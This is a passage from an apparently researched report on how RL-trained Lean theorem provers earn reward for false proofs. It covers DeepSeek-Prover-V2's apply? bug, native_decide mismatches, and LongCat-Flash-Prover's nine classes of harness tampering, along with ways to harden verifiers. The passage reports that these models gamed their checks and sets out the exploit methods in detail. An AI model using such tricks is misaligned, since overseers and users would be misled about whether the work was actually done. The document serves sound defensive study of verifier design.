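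Developers of provers also use sorry. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a general-purpose model outlines a proof as a series of intermediate claims, with sorry in place of each claim's proof. A smaller prover then tries to replace every sorry with a proof. The outlines are useful because Lean can check that the claims fit together before any of them has been proved.

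The command #print axioms, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The list for the complete proof about even numbers contains at most the three standard axioms, while the list for the version with a gap also contains sorryAx. The Lean Language Reference recommends this check because the editor marks a theorem as accepted even if it relies on a lemma whose own proof is incomplete.

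A harness that only looks for warnings has the same weakness. If a model proves a lemma with sorry and derives the main theorem from it, Lean's warning is about the lemma, so a harness that checks only the messages about the main theorem will miss it. Searching the model's text for the word "sorry" would catch this example, but not a gap in an imported file or one that a tactic created without the word appearing in the source. It could also reject a complete proof because a comment contains the word. The axiom list has none of these problems because Lean computes it from the stored proof terms.

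Tactics can create gaps because Lean tries to continue after an error. If part of a proof fails, Lean reports an error and fills the hole with a placeholder. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.16.0 (2025-02-03)* (2025) calls this a synthetic sorry because the elaborator inserts it, not the user. Lean can then elaborate the rest of the file and show the user all the errors at once. To keep one mistake from producing many confusing messages, Lean suppresses later errors whose text contains a synthetic sorry. This is safe as long as whatever created the placeholder has already reported an error.

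### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs

A prover trained by reinforcement learning benefited from one tactic that broke this convention. At the end of April 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in two versions, with 7 billion (7B) and 671 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues reported that the larger version solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark of problems from the Putnam competition. They had trained it using GRPO, with a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 if it didn't. Jiang posted the record on the Lean forum (*DeepSeek-Prover V2*, 2025), and George Tsoukalas replied that he had asked DeepSeek for the proofs so that he could validate them before adding the model to the leaderboard.

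Within two days, forum users had found false proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three: a miniF2F solution and two PutnamBench solutions from the 7B model. All three used `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for lemmas that might fit the current goal and prints suggestions. It is meant to help someone still writing a proof. If `apply?` can't finish the goal, it closes the goal with a synthetic sorry, and it did so without reporting an error.

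In *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, Zhu (2025) traced what happened next in Lean 4.9.0, the version that DeepSeek used. In the false proofs, Lean hit another error while elaborating the theorem. It suppressed the error message, which contained a synthetic sorry, but the error still stopped the elaboration. Lean therefore never reached the step that sends the theorem to the kernel and adds it to the environment. That step would also have produced the warning about sorry, so the run ended without reporting an error or a warning.

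Several checks that people normally rely on missed this. In Zhu's tests, the editor showed no problems, and a build set to fail on any warning succeeded. lean4checker, a tool that runs stored proofs through the kernel again, also reported no error, probably because there was no stored theorem to recheck. DeepSeek's pipeline lacked a check that the theorem existed. Running #print axioms on the theorem's name would have provided one, since Lean reports an error if the name is unknown. A program that Rob Lewis maintains for grading students' homework would also have done so. When Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, tried that program on a minimal example in Lean 4.9.0, it reported that the declaration was not in the submission.

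Morrison classified the fault as a user interface bug. The kernel had not accepted anything false, and no later proof could cite the missing theorem. Morrison added that any AI pipeline should itself check that the claimed theorem is in the environment. The classification is fair, but a harness that treats the absence of errors as success still gives the model the same reward for a proof the kernel never received as for one it accepted.

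The proof in the miniF2F case looks ordinary. The theorem is that if n nonnegative real numbers have a product of 1, then their sum is at least n. This follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which the model sensibly states as an intermediate step, but its attempt to prove that step has a gap. Zhu also noticed that Lean treats the exponent 1/m in the step as division of natural numbers, and so rounds it down to 0 whenever m is at least 2. Anything to the power of 0 is 1, so the step then amounts to claiming that the average of any m nonnegative numbers is at least 1. That is false, so nobody could have proved the step as written.

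In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, forum user GasStationManager (2025) gave the proof to two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both identified the line with `apply?` as the problem without running Lean. But both also rejected a valid proof by the same prover because they could not follow its chains of tactics. Adding such a check to the reward would have prevented this false acceptance but caused some false rejections.

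Public criticism went further than the evidence. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research institute Epoch AI, as saying that the forum discussion suggested "the PutnamBench proofs are nonsense". The two documented PutnamBench cases came from the 7B model, not the larger one that produced the headline figure of 49.

Lean 4.9.0 was already old, and versions from 4.13.0 onward reported the error in Zhu's original example. Zhu then found a related form of the bug in the then-current version. The developers fixed it in a release candidate of Lean 4.20.0, three days after the first report.

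How the model came to write these proofs is less clear. Zhu thought the model found the bug by generating proofs on a very large scale and then exploited it. Jason Rute pointed out in GasStationManager's thread that nobody there had seen the model's written reasoning, which might present the faulty line as an ordinary step. For the same reason, Rute doubted that planting known falsehoods in the training set would reliably expose such bugs. A language model may not seriously attempt to prove an obviously false statement, so the falsehoods would have to be subtle. In the miniF2F case, the theorem was true and only a step inside the proof was false.

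### An audit of every accepted proof

Three proofs are too few to show how common the problem was. Vamshi and Yang (2026) provide better figures in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, though they set out to test a search method. They ran three published provers on four benchmarks, listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled, and removed the proofs that depended on sorryAx. When a removed proof contained a construction known from the DeepSeek case, they deleted that construction and confirmed that the proof no longer compiled.

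They compared two ways of using the same number of attempts. In plain sampling, the model writes complete proofs independently. In tree search, it also proposes intermediate steps in plain English, writes proofs based on them, and rates how useful each step is. The search then prioritises branches with high ratings and many accepted proofs. The harness compiled each proof with Lean 4.15.0 and scanned it for `sorry`.

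On the 659 problems of PutnamBench, the 7B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 gave these results:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Removed | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

With 128 attempts, more than 40% of the apparent successes were false under either method. The extra attempts raised plain sampling's score by five problems before the audit but by only one after it, so most of the gain was spurious. This would be expected if the model can find valid proofs for the easier problems within a few attempts, because further attempts then go mainly to problems where a false acceptance is the most likely way to pass. Each configuration was run only once, so a difference of a few problems could be due to chance.

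Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the false proofs to the tree search, although a false acceptance raises the score of its branch and may lead the search to spend more attempts there. With 128 attempts, false proofs made up 43% of the successes in tree search and 44% in plain sampling. Tree search also solved more problems than plain sampling both before the audit (44 to 18) and after it (25 to 10).

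Vamshi and Yang say that the behaviour documented for Lean 4.9.0 persists in 4.15.0, but the two failures are different. In 4.9.0 the theorem was missing from the environment, so there were no axioms to list for it. In 4.15.0 the theorem was present, the kernel had checked its proof term, and its axiom list correctly included sorryAx. When Morrison tried the minimal example in that version, Lean printed its usual warning and the homework grader reported that the proof contained sorry. Lean 4.15.0 therefore recorded the gap, but the harness did not act on it.

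Developers had a reason not to use the newest Lean, because a model that learned an older version of the library makes mistakes in a newer one. Vamshi and Yang cite measurements of another prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, which scored 90% on miniF2F with a library version from the time of Lean 4.9 and 80% with one from the time of Lean 4.19. Developers who upgrade to get rid of a bug may therefore see a lower score even if no false proofs were inflating the old one.

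The model's weights were frozen during the audit, so its tendency to write such proofs must have existed beforehand, although the audit's abstract describes the finding as reward hacking. The tendency probably came from training, because the other two provers faced the same problems and the same harness, and none of their accepted proofs depended on sorryAx. Ren and colleagues report that they fine-tuned the 7B model on outputs that the larger model had produced during reinforcement learning, added proofs that Lean had accepted in earlier rounds, and then ran reinforcement learning on the 7B model itself. If these stages used the same version of Lean as the evaluation, the model could have learned to write false proofs in any of them.

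The audit doesn't show whether the model copied the habit from its training examples or learned it because it was rewarded. Measuring how often the model wrote such proofs before and after reinforcement learning would help. Repeating the training with a harness that checks for the theorem and its axioms, then comparing the two models, would be even better.

The habit also failed on some problem sets. On a set of 200 graduate-level physics problems, the 7B model wrote the known constructions for only one problem, and none of those attempts compiled. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model didn't know the physics definitions well enough to build the surrounding proof. They did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the results on miniF2F. The model knew the material there, and some attempts contained the same constructions, but none of these attempts succeeded.

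### Axioms in the problem files

An axiom can also be in the file before the model writes anything. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' audit reported 199 axiom findings, half of all its certified issues. All of them come from ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek published with DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The audit found none in the other 12 benchmark variants.

If an axiom states the conclusion of the problem, a model can prove the theorem by citing it. An axiom that contradicts other things in the environment is worse, since it makes every theorem provable. But many axioms in a problem file could be harmless. For example, a writer might declare as an axiom that a function f is increasing, when this should be a hypothesis of the theorem. The audit's findings show that provers had an opportunity to cheat, but it doesn't report that any of them did.

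Even harmless axioms of this kind cause trouble for a harness. If it permits only the three standard axioms, it will reject every proof that uses the information about f, which may make the problem impossible. If it permits whatever axioms the problem file declares, it will also accept a proof that cites a conclusion misplaced among them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that problem files declare no axioms. Writers can instead state the given facts as hypotheses of the theorem, where readers can see them and automatic tools can search them for contradictions. Contradictory hypotheses make only that theorem vacuous, whereas a contradictory axiom affects everything after it.

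Benchmark writers also use sorry to mark where a solution should go. This adds the unproved statement to the environment as a theorem, which anything further down the file can cite. If a harness leaves the original statement in place and lets the model prove the same claim under another name, the model can prove it by citing the original. The axiom list would still reveal this, because the new theorem also depends on sorryAx. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend Lean's proof_wanted command, which states a theorem without adding it to the environment, so the model cannot cite it.

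A model can write axioms into its own output, as LongCat-Flash-Prover did during training, so cleaning the problem files is not enough by itself. The harness needs to check every axiom the finished theorem depends on against a list of permitted ones.

### How native_decide trusts a computation

Some theorems can be proved by a finite calculation. One miniF2F problem comes down to the claim that exactly 11 natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. A computer can check this by counting the divisors of each number, without using the fact that the 11 numbers are the squares of the primes from 2 to 31. In Lean, a proposition is decidable if it comes with a procedure that determines whether it is true and supplies a proof of the answer.

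The tactic decide settles such a claim by evaluating the procedure according to the rules of the logic, and needs no additional axiom. The kernel does this evaluation while checking the proof, unfolding definitions and simplifying until it reaches an answer. This is slow because the kernel manipulates logical terms and was not designed to run programs. *Proofs by computation* (Mitra, 2025) calls the method inefficient and, for some kinds of recursion, impractical. GasStationManager notes that DeepSeek's solution to the divisor problem, which relies heavily on evaluation, passed the checkers but took a lot of computation and memory.

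native_decide is much faster because it runs the procedure as an ordinary program. In current versions of Lean, it works as follows:

1. Lean compiles the decision procedure and the functions that it calls.
2. The tactic runs the compiled program.
3. If the program returns true, the tactic adds an axiom stating that the procedure's value is true.
4. The proof term derives the claim from this axiom, and the kernel checks the derivation.

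For the divisor problem, the kernel would check that the claim follows if the counting procedure returns true. It would not count anything itself.

Through Lean 4.28, the kernel itself called the compiled code while checking a proof. The proof contained the computation and a general axiom, Lean.ofReduceBool. The axiom list showed Lean.ofReduceBool and Lean.trustCompiler, whatever the computation was. *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced the present design in February 2026, and it came into use with version 4.29.0. Each computation now has its own axiom, automatically named to identify the theorem and the tactic.

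The new axioms are narrower, so a reader can see which result a proof assumes and could confirm it by other means, such as a slow evaluation in the kernel. But according to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, Lean.trustCompiler no longer appears in the list of axioms. A harness that rejects proofs by looking for that name will silently stop detecting native_decide after an upgrade. A harness that permits only the three standard axioms works with either design.

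Someone who accepts a proof by native_decide trusts more than the compiler. Library authors can attach a separate implementation to a definition to make programs fast. The kernel always uses the definition, while compiled code uses the replacement, and Lean does not in general require a proof that the two agree. Carneiro (2025) described this in *ofReduceBool and all that* as trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler", and concluded that the old axiom was useful only for checking that a proof does not depend on it.

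In practice, native_decide often does something harmless. GasStationManager found that 11 of Kimina-Prover's published miniF2F solutions used it, while all the others passed a strict checker. In the one example GasStationManager described in detail, the tactic counted the elements of a small set, according to o3's explanation. There is little reason to doubt such a result. The Lean Language Reference also describes compiled code as generally trustworthy within certain established tactics. One is bv_decide, which proves facts about fixed-length bit strings. An external solver searches for an answer, and compiled code then verifies the solver's certificate, so a user needs to trust the verification code but not the solver.

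An audit that looks only for missing proofs could easily overlook these. Vamshi and Yang removed a proof only if it depended on sorryAx, so they would have counted a proof by native_decide as a success. They found that no proof from Kimina's smaller model used sorryAx, but some of those proofs could still have used compiled code.

native_decide is risky because one wrong answer is enough to prove anything. Suppose a function's definition gives 0 for some input but its compiled version gives 1. The kernel can prove that the value is 0, and native_decide can prove that it is 1. Together these imply 0 = 1, from which every proposition follows. In an ordinary program, the same mismatch might affect only a few unusual inputs.

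Compiled code has repeatedly disagreed with its definition. In a forum discussion started by Rute (2025), *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, Lean users collected several ways in which this had led to a proof of False, Lean's name for the proposition that has no proof. Some needed only features that a prover could use inside a normal proof. At the end of July, Rute reported that one appeared to have been fixed, but Robin Arnez replied that the compiler had only become better at optimizing the example and that a variant still worked. Cameron Zwarich, who was working on a fix, then proposed to repair all the known faults, starting with those that people using reinforcement learning were most likely to encounter.

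Rute also warned against banning particular tactics by searching for their names, because one of the known examples called the underlying function directly and never mentioned native_decide. The axiom list would still show the dependence. A ban based on that list would rule out proofs of some easy theorems, and perhaps of some hard ones that need a large calculation, but it would also prevent rewards for proofs that rely on a mismatch somewhere in the compiled library. This tradeoff seems worthwhile for training, especially as developers can still run such proofs separately and check the calculations another way. GasStationManager fairly objected that excluding the compiler from the proof gains less for users who want guarantees about a program that will actually run, because they have to trust the compiler anyway.

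### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a short, deliberately absurd proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has been known to be true since the 1990s. Lean 4.33.1 marked the proof as correct. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the proof depends on a fault in the function that extracts part of a string. For certain out-of-range requests, the function's definition returns the empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole original string.

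Trail of Bits states that this was not a fault in the kernel. Its article lists the proof's axioms, and besides the three standard ones there is a fourth with native_decide in its name, which confirms that the proof used compiled code. The proof obtained one value of the function from the definition and a contradictory value from compiled code. The kernel correctly accepted a valid derivation of Fermat's Last Theorem from axioms that included a false one.

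The proof would have passed a harness that relies on Lean's marks of success, but not one that permits only the standard axioms. If a harness permits native_decide, printing the axioms would not reveal the false one, because it looks like the harmless ones behind Kimina-Prover's counts. Someone would have to read what the axiom asserts and check the value independently.

The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the part that made memory access unsafe about three hours after the report, and removed the remaining mismatch between the two versions of the function within five days. But they acted only because somebody reported the fault. A prover that found the same mismatch during training would have collected rewards until somebody looked at its proofs.

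Trail of Bits found the fault while testing a new code-review method with GPT-5.6. The case makes it harder to assume that such faults are too obscure for a language model to find, but it doesn't show that a prover would discover such a mismatch by sampling, because reading Lean's source for mistakes is a different task from writing proofs. The axiom list exposes these faults when they enter a proof through compiled code, but a fault in the kernel can let a false proof pass without any extra axiom.

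## Loopholes in the software around the kernel

Lean can list the axioms behind the theorem stored under a given name, but the list doesn't show whether that theorem is the one the developers set. Even when the kernel is sound and the proof uses only standard axioms, the harness can wrongly pass it by compiling the wrong text, comparing too little of it or misreading the output.

### What a harness has to get right

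A harness usually combines a header of library imports, the formal statement and the model's text into one file, then runs Lean on it. If the model returns a complete file, a poorly written harness may compile that file without ever using its own copy of the statement. The benchmark *lean eval* prevents this by letting the solver write only in a submission file and its helpers. The solver cannot change the statement, the configuration or the fixed file that connects the statement to the submission.

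The harness also has to confirm which theorem Lean checked. A successful compilation only means that Lean found no errors in the file, so the file still compiles if the model proves an easier theorem instead. The model can also give the easier theorem the intended theorem's name, so the harness has to compare the statements as well as the names. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a reward based mainly on the output's format and whether the proof compiled. Under those two parts alone, proving an easier theorem would earn the same reward as proving the intended one.

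A theorem statement can match the expected text exactly and still mean something else, because Lean interprets names and symbols according to the code that comes before them. For example, if the model is allowed to write code above the theorem about even numbers, it can give `+` and `*` another meaning. The statement would still pass the harness's text comparison, although Lean had checked a different claim.

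A harness can also misread Lean's output. According to Vamshi and Yang, the Kimina Lean Server, an open-source program for checking many proofs in parallel, returns a success status, any error messages and a flag for sorry for each file. The harness turns this into pass or fail. But a Lean file can print its own messages while it compiles, so a harness that searches the output for a phrase indicating success may find one that the submission printed. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes the same fault in rewards for ordinary programming tasks, where a verifier that accepts printed output as evidence can reward code that doesn't do the task.

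The riskiest rule is to pass a proof whenever no errors are reported. Lean has a command that makes it ignore the rest of a file. If the target theorem comes after that command, a text search will find it but Lean will never check it. Lean will also ignore any request for the axiom list that the harness adds at the bottom of the file. A process that runs out of time or memory may also stop before it reports anything, which leaves the list of errors empty. The safe rule is to pass a proof only on positive evidence that Lean has stored the right theorem, and to treat a missing result as a failure. This rule will reject some correct proofs because they are slow to check.

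DeepSeek missed the `apply?` bug because it had no such rule. According to Huajian Xin, one of the model's developers, the team seemed to have checked proofs only through Lean's REPL, an interactive program that takes Lean text and returns messages (reported in Rute, 2025, *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*).

Several sensible checks can still leave one of these duties uncovered. Hatfield (2026), in *zero-trust AI benchmark*, presented a harness for 297 unsolved conjectures from Google DeepMind's collection. It treated every warning as an error, banned 19 words such as `sorry` and `native_decide`, and inspected the axioms. Adomas Baliuka replied that Lean code can pass these checks and appear to prove a theorem without doing so. Hatfield agreed that the checks didn't cover redefinitions or altered statements. The benchmark was also wrong to count the one proof that had passed as a solved conjecture.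 The proof, which Gemini 3 Flash found in 178 seconds, may have been flawless, but it established an easy bound that was already in the literature and that the collection had mistakenly labelled as open.

### The LongCat-Flash-Prover incident

The clearest case of a prover exploiting its harness during training comes from Meituan, a Chinese technology company that published an open model with 560 billion parameters in March 2026. The model translates problems into Lean and proves them. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model learned to pass the checks without proving the theorems it was given.

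The weakness came from letting the model write above the target theorem. The model needs to do this because, on hard problems, it first writes a sketch with gaps to fill later, much like DeepSeek-Prover-V2's outlines, but with the unproved claims as separate lemmas placed before the target theorem. The harness let it add lemmas, definitions and instances, as well as commands that import files or allow short forms of the names in a library section. The harness then checked that the whole file compiled and that the definition of the target theorem had not changed, but the model could edit everything else.

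Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, the share of training attempts that passed rose abruptly. The team found that the model was exploiting the editable context. Wang and colleagues trace this weakness to the existing open-source evaluation pipeline, so other teams that relied on the same checks would have had it too.

The sudden rise is not surprising. Many ways of tampering with the context work on almost any theorem, whereas a new proof technique applies only to some. Once a few attempts have earned a reward through tampering, the model can repeat the method across the training set.

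Further training would not have corrected the habit. At step 100, about 97.6% of the model's outputs passed the old checks. If that rate were the same for every problem, all eight attempts would pass in about 82% of groups, and those groups have no effect on the model under the team's variant of GRPO. In the other groups, the update would favour the attempts that passed, most of which were cheating.

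The sudden rise led the team to investigate. Tan's models exploited weak specifications in Dafny, but their reward curve could be mistaken for ordinary progress. A loophole that worked on only one theorem in a hundred would be even harder to notice.

### Nine classes of cheating

The team compared the benchmark problems with the model's outputs and identified nine classes of cheating. Four of them leave the text of the target theorem intact but change what it means. The model may redefine a concept that the statement mentions, or alter a definition that came with the problem. It may supply a new instance, which is Lean's way of specifying how a general notion such as divisibility applies to a particular type. Or it may declare a variable above the theorem that adds an assumption, possibly a contradictory one. In all four cases the kernel can correctly check a valid proof of the altered theorem,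 and the axiom list can contain nothing unusual. The checks did not compare the statement's meaning after elaboration, including every definition it depends on, with that of the original.

The crudest kind of exploit replaces the target theorem with a trivial one of the same name. Comparing the text of the two statements should catch this, and the team's harness already made this comparison.

Another class of loophole introduces unproved assumptions, such as an axiom from which everything follows. It works when the harness doesn't check the list of axioms a proof uses. The early-exit command described above is a separate class, which a harness would stop by requiring the theorem to be in the environment.

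The model also used modifiers that exempt a definition from some of Lean's usual checks, such as the check that a recursive definition terminates. An argument written this way can rely on its own conclusion. Lean keeps such definitions separate from theorems, so a harness could reject them by confirming that the target's name refers to an ordinary theorem. The last class adds new syntax or small programs that change how Lean processes the file or suppress its errors. It is the hardest to rule out because the submission can interfere with the checks themselves.

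Wang and colleagues illustrate each class on a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition. Some of the illustrations are partly hypothetical. In one, they ask the reader to imagine that the problem had come with a definition it doesn't contain. They explain how each kind of cheating works, but not how often the model used it.

### The repair and what it measured

To close the loopholes, the team wrote a small program that parses Lean text into a syntax tree of the file's commands and their parts. The program compares the submission's tree with the original problem's and rejects the kinds of tampering described above. Unlike a search for banned words, this check isn't affected by comments.

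The team then went back to step 80 and resumed training with the stricter reward. To compare the results, they had the cheating model from step 100 and the repaired one from step 96 write proofs for 1,024 training problems. They applied the checks one after another:

| Passed | Cheating model (step 100) | Repaired model (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| And the check of the target theorem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
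| And the syntax-tree check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The old harness would have accepted 999 of the cheating model's proofs, but 713 of these (71%) failed the syntax-tree check. For the repaired model, 203 of 702 (29%) failed. The old check of the target theorem rejected only four of the cheating model's outputs that had compiled.

If the syntax-tree check were always right, the old harness would have a false-acceptance probability ε of about 70% on the cheating model's outputs (713 of 1,024) and 20% on the repaired model's (203 of 1,024). The harness is the same, so the difference comes from the policy. A developer who chose between the models by the old pass rate would have picked the cheating model, 999 to 702, although far fewer of its proofs survived the stricter check.

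The cheating model may have been able to prove more than 286 of the theorems. The old reward was the same for a trick as for a proof, so the model may have cheated on many theorems that it could have proved. The comparison also doesn't show how well the repaired model avoids cheating in general, because the syntax-tree check that measured its improvement was also part of its reward. If that check has loopholes of its own, training may have begun to reinforce their use, and a count based on the same check would miss those cases.

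A check based on a syntax tree may have loopholes, because the tree represents the text of a file, while the meaning of a name depends on what Lean finds when it looks the name up. Users can also add notation that changes Lean's grammar partway through a file, so a separate parser has to either follow these changes or forbid them.

None of the nine classes covers native_decide, which relies on compiled code. This is another gap, at least for developers who permit only the three standard axioms. One of Wang and colleagues' example sketches, for a problem from the 1969 Putnam competition, uses native_decide to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. That computation is harmless, but to catch native_decide, a harness has to check the axiom list as well as the syntax tree.

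The axiom list needs care in this system too. When the model searches a large tree of lemmas, the software presents proved lemmas as axioms and omits their proofs to save space in the model's context. This creates the same dilemma as axioms in problem files. The harness has to track which axioms stand for finished proofs and restore those proofs before the final check.

### Valid proofs that a strict check might reject

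After the repaired model had trained for 16 steps with the stricter reward, 29% of the proofs that passed the old checks still failed the new one. The model had already begun to cheat before step 80, which probably explains some of these failures. But some of the 203 proofs could also be valid.

Much of what the nine classes forbid has legitimate uses. Lean users introduce notation to keep formulas readable, declare a variable once for a series of theorems, and supply an instance when Lean cannot find one. A helper lemma could use any of these without affecting the target theorem. If the syntax-tree check rejects every command of a certain kind, it will reject legitimate proofs that use the command along with the dishonest ones, which increases the false-rejection probability δ.

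The counts in the table are consistent with both explanations. If the syntax-tree check accepts nothing false and the old checks rejected nothing valid, the repaired model proved between 499 and 702 of the theorems and the cheating model between 286 and 999, depending on how many of the proofs rejected by the syntax-tree check were valid. These ranges overlap, so the counts alone don't establish that the repaired model proved more, but the sudden jump in the pass rate and the tampering that the team found make it very likely. Someone could measure the false rejections by running the repaired model's 203 rejected proofs through a checker that compares elaborated statements and their definitions and also inspects the axioms, then counting those that pass.

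Even if a strict check turned out to reject a substantial share of valid proofs, it could still be worth using. In a May 2025 forum discussion that included Böving and Nowak, Rute argued that a checker may reject a few valid proofs it can't support but must never accept a false one. This is a good rule for training too. If the harness rejects a proof because it introduces notation, the model can usually write the same argument without the notation and earn the reward. Rewarding a false proof is worse, because it can teach the model a method to use instead of proving theorems. False rejections do more harm on the hardest theorems, where the rejected proof may have been the only success in its group.

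### Evidence from other provers

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is the other well-documented case of a prover trained by reinforcement learning whose false proofs passed its developers' checks. Those proofs relied on a single bug that worked only in certain cases, whereas LongCat-Flash-Prover found several general methods and used them on most of its training problems.

Some people have looked for cheating and found little. GasStationManager checked Kimina-Prover's miniF2F solutions with SafeVerify, a strict checker built to withstand this kind of manipulation, and the result is fairly good evidence that those proofs contain no such tricks. Meituan's harness was based on a server from the same project as Kimina-Prover, so a model can evidently train in a similar setting without filling its published solutions with these tricks. Vamshi and Yang also got clean results for two provers, but these are weaker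 evidence because a proof of an altered theorem can have a normal axiom list.

Both checks covered solutions to benchmark problems. Cheating during training is harder for outsiders to study, because developers rarely publish the millions of attempts that a training run produces. In February 2026, the month before Meituan's account appeared, Baliuka wrote in Hatfield's discussion that he knew of no language model using such hacks to cheat on benchmarks, though he expected it might happen, especially with direct feedback from the proof assistant.

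Lean users disagree about how strict the check inside the training loop needs to be. After the DeepSeek case, GasStationManager recommended in Rute's thread that laboratories use the safest available checking during training, arguing that this would be slower but better than trying to repair the model after using a lot of compute to train it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also advise developers to build the strictest verification into the reward. Rute proposed a compromise in GasStationManager's thread. Developers would use a fast check during reinforcement learning, and would run a more thorough one periodically to find faults in the fast one, as well as on every result they announce.

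The compromise would have worked well for LongCat-Flash-Prover. At step 100, 71% of the accepted proofs failed the strict check, so a random sample of three would have contained at least one failure about 98% of the time. It works less well for rare exploits. If one accepted proof in 1,000 were false, a random sample of 100 would contain no false proofs about 90% of the time, and training would continue to reward the exploit. The stricter reward therefore seems preferable wherever developers have the resources for it. Where they don't, they could at least recheck every accepted proof that was the only one in its group.

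Developers can also test a harness before any model trains against it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* does this for verifiers of code and tool calls by feeding them faulty answers and seeing which they accept. For Lean, developers can use examples of the nine classes as tests, and a harness that accepts any of these examples isn't ready for training. Planted falsehoods may also work better here than Rute expected, because a model that has learned to change the meaning of a statement or skip the check may do so whether or not the theorem is true.

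### Files that run code while they compile

All the checks described so far rely on Lean returning correct results to the harness. If the checks run in the same process as the submission, whether those results are correct depends on the submission itself.

Compiling a Lean file runs programs, because tactics are programs, mostly written in Lean. In the theorem about even numbers, `obtain` and `rw` each run code that manipulates terms and goals. Users can also write their own tactics, notation and commands in Lean and use them later in the same file. Such programs are called metaprograms because they operate on Lean code. They are a large part of Lean's appeal because they let mathematicians automate routine arguments without waiting for Lean's developers.

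Running a tactic is normally safe because the kernel checks whatever term the tactic builds. But the tactic runs in the same process as the kernel and the environment, and the Lean Language Reference warns that metaprograms can use low-level functions to add theorems to the environment without any check by the kernel. It also mentions that someone could use Lean's extensibility to change how Lean interprets a theorem statement.

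A harness may compile a submission and then check, in the same process, whether the target theorem exists, what it states and which axioms it uses. These are the right things to check, but the results come from an environment that the submission's code could have altered. A metaprogram may also have changed the command that prints the results. Adding more checks of this kind doesn't solve the problem, because they all depend on the same process.

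Checking proofs quickly makes separation harder. Starting Lean and loading its mathematical library takes time, and a training run may have to check millions of proofs. According to Vamshi and Yang, the Kimina Lean Server keeps a pool of running Lean processes and sends proofs to them as they arrive. This saves time, but if a submission altered one of these processes, the change could also affect the verdicts on later submissions. Developers would then see false acceptances in files that contained nothing suspicious.

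LongCat-Flash-Prover's use of metaprograms suggests that a model can discover at least the simpler forms of this attack during training. Forbidding new syntax and metaprograms in submissions removes the easiest routes, and it gives up fairly little because most competition problems don't need custom tactics. But the restriction can fail if the harness misses one of these constructs in the text, or if one of the library's own tactics runs code that a submission supplies in some other form.

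It is more dependable to run the submission's code in one process and check the result in another. The *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, a program for marking students' homework, already works this way. It has a sandboxed process rebuild the relevant declarations in a student's file, then exports them and passes them to the kernel again, so it doesn't rely on its own elaboration of the file.

Running the final check in a separate process also changes how much a kernel flaw matters. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that only a malicious metaprogram in the same process could exploit. According to the release notes for version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026), such a program already had "other, blunter, ways" to get bad proofs accepted, so the bug made little difference. A separate final check closes those other ways, so a false proof has to get past the kernel itself.

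## Bugs in the kernel itself

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a kernel accept a proof that its logic doesn't allow. People usually demonstrate one by getting the kernel to accept a proof of False, because every other theorem then follows. A user defines a function on a type in Lean by giving its result for each way of building a value of that type. There is no way to build a value of False, so a function on False needs no cases, and Lean's rules provide one from False to any proposition. Given a proof of False, such a function can return a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis or of its negation.

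A kernel bug that allows a proof of False could earn a prover far more reward in training than a faulty statement. A weak or vacuous statement can earn reward on only one problem, whereas the same derivation of False would work on every problem in the training set. The axiom list could look normal, and comparing the proved theorem with the intended one would show no difference, since they would be the same. Deliberately including false statements among the problems could expose the exploit, because it would prove them too.

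### Faults in the logic and faults in the program

A kernel can accept a proof of False because its logic is contradictory. In the early 1970s Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction in a type theory by Per Martin-Löf that included a type of all types. A second checker won't catch the problem, because any program that follows the rules correctly will accept the contradiction, so the only remedy is to change the rules.

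More often the rules are sound but the kernel fails to follow them, typically because a programmer left out a check. Another checker that includes the check will reject the bad proof. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the proof-assistant blog Machine Logic, notes that Isabelle and many other systems have had soundness bugs. The Lean kernel bugs of 2026 appear to be of this kind, since their fixes corrected code and Carneiro's consistency proof for Lean's logic still stands.

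The distinction holds only if someone has written the rules down separately from the program. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* questions whether anyone has fully done this for Lean. In it, two specialists called Max and Thomas bet on whether a false proof will fool the Lean community. Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms, would like a specified type theory to replace one defined implicitly by "whatever the kernel accepts". He considers inductive types a particular weak spot. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its values, as the natural numbers are built from zero and the successor function. The project to verify lean4lean has yet to formalize some of the more complicated inductive types, and several of the bugs of 2026 involved them.

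For a harness, it also matters whether a bug survives export. Lean can write a finished development to a file that lists its definitions and proof terms but contains no programs to run. Some kernel bugs can be exploited only by hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, so a fresh process that reads the exported file is safe from them. But if a bug makes the kernel accept an invalid definition or proof term, the kernel will accept it again when it checks the exported file.

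### Stérin's search in March 2026

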